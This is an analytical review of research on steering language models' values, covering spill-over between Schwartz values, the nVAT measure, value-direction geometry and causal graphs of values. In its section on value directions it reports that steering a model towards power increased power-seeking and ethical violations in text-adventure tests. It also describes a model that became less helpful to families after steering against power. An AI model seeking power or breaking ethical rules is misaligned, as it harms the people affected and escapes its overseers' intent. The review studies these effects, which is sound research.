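Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation. They gave GPT-4o 25 profiles that mentioned only a gender, age group, race, religion, political leaning, income or level of education. Every profile raised security and lowered benevolence, by averages of 0.33 and 0.45, although none named a value. Giving the model any profile seems to cause this shift. Relative to that shift, naming benevolence raised it by about 0.56, similar to the effect of naming other values. The profiles also lowered universalism by 0.34 on average, so perhaps a third of the 1.10 fall under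 the power prompt is unrelated to power.

The scoring itself adds some correlation between values, because related values such as power and achievement are likely to be scored on some of the same replies. Subtracting the average rating, like centring people's answers, also means that a rise in some scores lowers others. The pattern is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o does not treat the values separately, but its size depends on the test.

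### Measuring how shifts move together

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, propose a general measure of spill-over. They had a language model write 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of twelve countries and eleven topics. For each scene and each of 56 narrow values, the model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, giving 29,568 actions. The researchers kept 9,002 for testing. The model being steered rated each action on a five-point scale before and after the change, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for Schwartz's ten values.

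The first measure is the average change in another value, divided by the size of the change in the target. In the *Value Portrait* results with power as the target, power rose by 0.55 and universalism fell by 1.10, so universalism's normalised change is −2.

The second measure, which gives the paper its title, asks whether values shift on the same items. Let δₛ(v) be the change in the score for value v on item s:

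δₛ(v) = score after steering − score before steering

For each pair of values u and w, R(u, w) is the rank correlation between their changes across items. The tax for the whole system of ten values is:

nVAT = √(sum of all R(u, w)² / 10)

The published figures fit this formula only if the sum leaves out each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1. The sum then counts each of the 45 pairs twice. If every pair has a correlation of 0.04 or −0.04, the sum is 90 × 0.04² = 0.144, and nVAT is √(0.144 / 10) = 0.12. A typical published figure of 0.12 therefore corresponds to correlations of about 0.04.

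Correlations this small can arise by chance. Ten unrelated values would produce an nVAT of about 0.03 on 9,002 independent items, and about 0.12 on 625. The test items are not independent, because they come from only about 80 scenes, so the chance level is probably above 0.03. Shuffling each value's changes among the scenes would give an estimate of it.

The two measures can also disagree. If a prompt lowered universalism by 0.5 on every item, the first measure would show a large side effect and the second would show none, because a constant change can't correlate with anything.

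### Prompts, fine-tuning and preference training

Chen and Shen steered four models with prompts containing two, four or eight examples of decisions that favour or reject a value. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to favour one answer over another. The table gives this model's averages over the three prompts or over the saved versions from each training run. A positive gain means the target value moved in the intended direction.

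| Target | Gain, prompts | nVAT, prompts | Gain, fine-tuning | nVAT, fine-tuning | Gain, DPO | nVAT, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise security | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Lower power | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Lower hedonism | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Lower stimulation | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

DPO disturbed the other values more than fine-tuning or prompts did when the target was power or security, and about as much as fine-tuning for the other two targets. Prompts achieved the largest gains on three targets. Their nVAT was the lowest of the three methods for hedonism, in between for security and slightly higher than the others for stimulation. This ranking of the methods is tentative because the differences in nVAT are mostly between 0.01 and 0.03, and the prompt figures vary by 0.01 to 0.02 when the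 researchers resample the scenes.

A bigger problem is that nVAT hardly depends on how far the target moved. With eight examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.83 on hedonism with an nVAT of 0.13. An early version of the DPO model moved by only −0.005 on power but had an nVAT of 0.12. Chen and Shen conclude that gain and tax are distinct aspects of a change. But if a change that barely moves its target has the usual tax, much of the tax may be background variation in the model's answers.

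Conformity, tradition and security often had the highest individual tax. These three values are adjacent on Schwartz's circle, so Chen and Shen argue that the measure recovers the circle without any information about it. This is weak support, because three values picked at random out of ten would be adjacent one time in twelve.

Their examples show more clearly what spill-over can look like. One is set at a crowded free health fair. Before steering, the model guides families to services and offers to watch their children. After steering against power, it avoids directing anyone and waits quietly while families manage alone. The prompt targeted dominance, but the model also became less helpful. They selected these examples because the change was large, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

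### The geometry of value directions

Spill-over could arise because a model represents different values in overlapping ways. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can estimate a direction for a value by averaging the activations for replies that express it and subtracting the average for replies that don't. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model express the value more.

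If a model's score on each value rises with its activations along that value's direction, the angle between two directions predicts how changing one value affects the other. Suppose the directions for power and universalism have length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.5. Adding one unit of the power direction to the activations raises them by 1 along power and lowers them by 0.5 along universalism, so the universalism score falls. If the cosine similarity were zero, the universalism score would not change.

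Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, estimated such directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of the ten values, they made one direction from ordinary replies and another from replies to prompts that asked for the value, then extracted the axis the two shared. A principal component analysis of the ten shared axes finds the few dimensions along which they differ most. The first two components accounted for 72.5% of the variance, whereas ten unrelated directions of equal length would give about 22%.

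When plotted on these two components, the values fall largely into Schwartz's four broad groups. After rotating and scaling the plot to fit the theoretical circle, the researchers found an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four groups. The ten separate values fit the circle better than random arrangements did. The differences between the ordinary and prompted directions showed no such circle, so the structure lies in what the two kinds of direction share.

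This structure comes partly from the text itself. A reply about caring for a neighbour may express both benevolence and universalism and so contribute to both directions. Overlap between the directions shows that the model represents such replies similarly, which may reflect how often the values occur together in text. The source of the overlap doesn't matter for predicting spill-over. The directions also affect behaviour outside value questionnaires. In a test based on text adventure games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering towards benevolence reduced both.

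### Different ways of steering give different geometries

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods of finding directions for the twenty values in a version of Schwartz's scheme. They subtracted the average direction, then computed the cosine similarity between the directions for each of the 190 pairs of values. They then calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and the ones expected if the values were evenly spaced around a circle.

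The first family of methods starts from differences in activations between answers that express a value and neutral answers. The second searches for whatever change makes the model produce the desired output. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

| Source of the directions | Agreement with the circle, base model | Agreement with the circle, after instruction tuning |
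|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no steering method | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| **From activation differences** | | |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| **From desired outputs** | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 |

Even the best result, a rank correlation of 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ranks. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because each value appears in nineteen pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The gap between the two families is more informative, because Abootorabi and colleagues report that both steer about equally well. A model can therefore be moved on a value along a direction that has almost no relation to Schwartz's theory, so spill-over depends partly on the method and not only on the model.

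They find the same division between the families with moral foundations theory instead of Schwartz's values. Larger models matched the circle more closely, while instruction tuning weakened the match. They also report that methods with better geometry had more human-like side effects, raising compatible values and lowering opposing ones.

Instruction tuning may weaken the circle because it rewards some values and discourages others regardless of where they lie on it. An assistant that learns to be helpful, cautious and respectful of users' choices must combine benevolence, security and self-direction, which belong to three broad groups. This could also be why GPT-4o raised security and self-direction together, though nobody has tested this explanation.

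### A causal graph of a model's values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tried to predict which values will move. They worked with two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, and 17 dimensions from existing questionnaires, such as achievement, empathy, resilience and social cynicism. The models answered under many settings:

- The researchers wrote 100 roles for building the graph, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, and also used an empty role.
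- They combined each role with 25 internal changes. For these they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each change made one feature 100 times stronger.
- A "yes" or "no" counted as +1 or −1 depending on whether it favoured the value, and an unsure answer as 0. The average over a value's questions was its score.

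This gave 2,525 sets of scores for each model. The Peter–Clark algorithm then turned them into a graph. It starts by linking every pair of values, then removes the link between any pair that is independent, or becomes independent when it holds some of the other values fixed. The remaining links represent direct coupling. To find directions, it looks for two unlinked values, A and B, that both link to C. If A and B are related only when it holds C fixed, it points both arrows at C, because two separate causes of one outcome become related among cases with the same outcome.

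According to the graph, steering one value should change every value reachable from it along the arrows, and no others. Kang and colleagues tested this on 25 new roles and on questions they had not used to build the graph. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a reference graph from Schwartz's theory and common sense.

| Model and method | Predicted to change: fitted graph | Predicted to change: reference graph | Predicted to stay: fitted graph | Predicted to stay: reference graph |
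|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 69% | 51% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemma, internal features | 57% | 43% | 51% | 53% |
| Llama, role prompts | 57% | 45% | 47% | 50% |
| Llama, internal features | 74% | 49% | 46% | 55% |

Each figure is the share of values that changed, so a good graph has high figures in the first pair of columns and low ones in the second. The fitted graph was right more often than the reference graph in every row. The reference graph did worse than chance, because the values it predicted would stay the same changed more often than those it predicted would change.

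Even with the fitted graph, about half of the values predicted to stay the same changed. Its lead may also be partly due to some values changing under almost any setting. A graph with arrows pointing to those values will look accurate even if it is wrong about what causes what. In addition, the algorithm assumes that no unmeasured cause affects several values at once, but a role is such a cause. In Gemma, a role prompt changed 14.6 of the 17 values on average. The arrows' directions are therefore hardly more reliable than those inferred from survey respondents.

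Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ markedly from human ones, but their evidence doesn't establish this because no human data went into the reference graph. The evidence shows that GPT-4o's account of how values influence one another predicts these two models poorly. Comparing the models with people would require giving people the same questionnaires and fitting a graph to their answers in the same way.

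### Using the couplings or removing them

A developer can try to limit spill-over without removing the couplings by choosing an intervention that affects fewer values. In the study by Kang and colleagues, changing one internal feature moved 4.3 values on average in Gemma and 4.2 in Llama, compared with 14.6 and 7.7 for a role prompt. A developer could try several features, keep the one that moves the target in the right direction, and use the graph to see which other values to check. However, unexpected changes were almost as common with features as with role prompts. Among values that the graph predicted would not change, 51% changed in Gemma and 46% in Llama, against 56% and 47% with role prompts. Changing features was also not consistently better than telling the model to favour or reject a value. It was better at raising values in Gemma and at lowering them in Llama.

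*Multi-Value Alignment*, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, takes the opposite approach and minimises the mutual information between values. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. For two normally distributed values with correlation r, it is:

I = −½ ln(1 − r²)

The penalty is 0.38 for a correlation of either −0.73 or +0.73, so it doesn't distinguish conflict between values from affinity. Reducing it to zero would turn the model into an independent-factor model.

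Removing the overlap between two values' directions probably weakens the intended change. Suppose the power and universalism directions have a cosine of −0.5. If a developer subtracts the part of the power direction that lies along universalism, universalism stays where it was, but each unit of the original direction raises power by 0.75 instead of 1. With a cosine of −0.9, it would raise power by only 0.19. Han, Lim and colleagues saw a similar loss when they removed the overlap between two directions for the same value, one from ordinary replies and one from prompted replies. On an English questionnaire with a six-point scale, the average effect of the ordinary directions fell from 1.86 to 0.23, and that of the prompted ones from 2.44 to 1.31. Directions for different values overlap less than this, so the loss should be smaller.

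Removing correlations among a model's weights on different values also can't remove links between values that come from the options it chooses between. Defying an order, for example, expresses self-direction but goes against conformity. If a model with independent weights comes to put more weight on self-direction, it will defy orders more often, and a test based on its actions will record a fall in conformity even though its weight on conformity hasn't changed.

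Choosing the intervention requires reliable knowledge of how the model's values are coupled, and the fitted graphs are not yet reliable enough to rule out side effects. Removing the couplings doesn't require this knowledge, but it also removes those that a developer might want to keep.

### When spill-over is a fault

Chen and Shen count every joint movement of values as a tax, whether its effect is good or bad. If a model's values shifted together as strongly as people's values did in the chat logs that Koo and colleagues analysed, its nVAT would be about 0.45, nearly three times the highest figure that Chen and Shen report for prompts. A model with no tax would therefore not resemble a person in how its values move together.

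Whether a change in other values is an error depends on what the instruction left open. Someone who asks a model only to answer as a person who prizes openness wants it to fill in that person's other values plausibly. In the surveys that Rudnev and colleagues combined, people one standard deviation above average on openness are, on average, 0.73 standard deviations below average on conservation. The model should therefore lower conservation by about that much, and leaving it unchanged is an error. GPT-4o made a change in the wrong direction when it raised security, a conservation value, after a prompt for self-direction, an openness value.

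A developer who changes one value in an existing assistant usually wants its other values to stay the same. Prompting GPT-4o to value achievement raised achievement by 0.19 and lowered universalism by 0.67. An assistant should not care less about the welfare of strangers just because many ambitious people may do so. Correlations across people are also a poor guide here because they describe how people differ from one another, not what happens when one person changes.

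Some spill-over neither matches the human pattern nor leaves the assistant's other values in place. For example, steering towards tradition lowered benevolence by 0.75, compared with an average fall of 0.45 under profiles that named no value, even though the two values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. This would particularly affect a user who asks for both values, since asking for one works against the other.

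A single total can't distinguish these cases. Researchers could instead report two figures for each steering method. The first would count any movement in the values that the instruction fixed as error. The second would measure how far the movement in the values it left open differs from what data on people predict.
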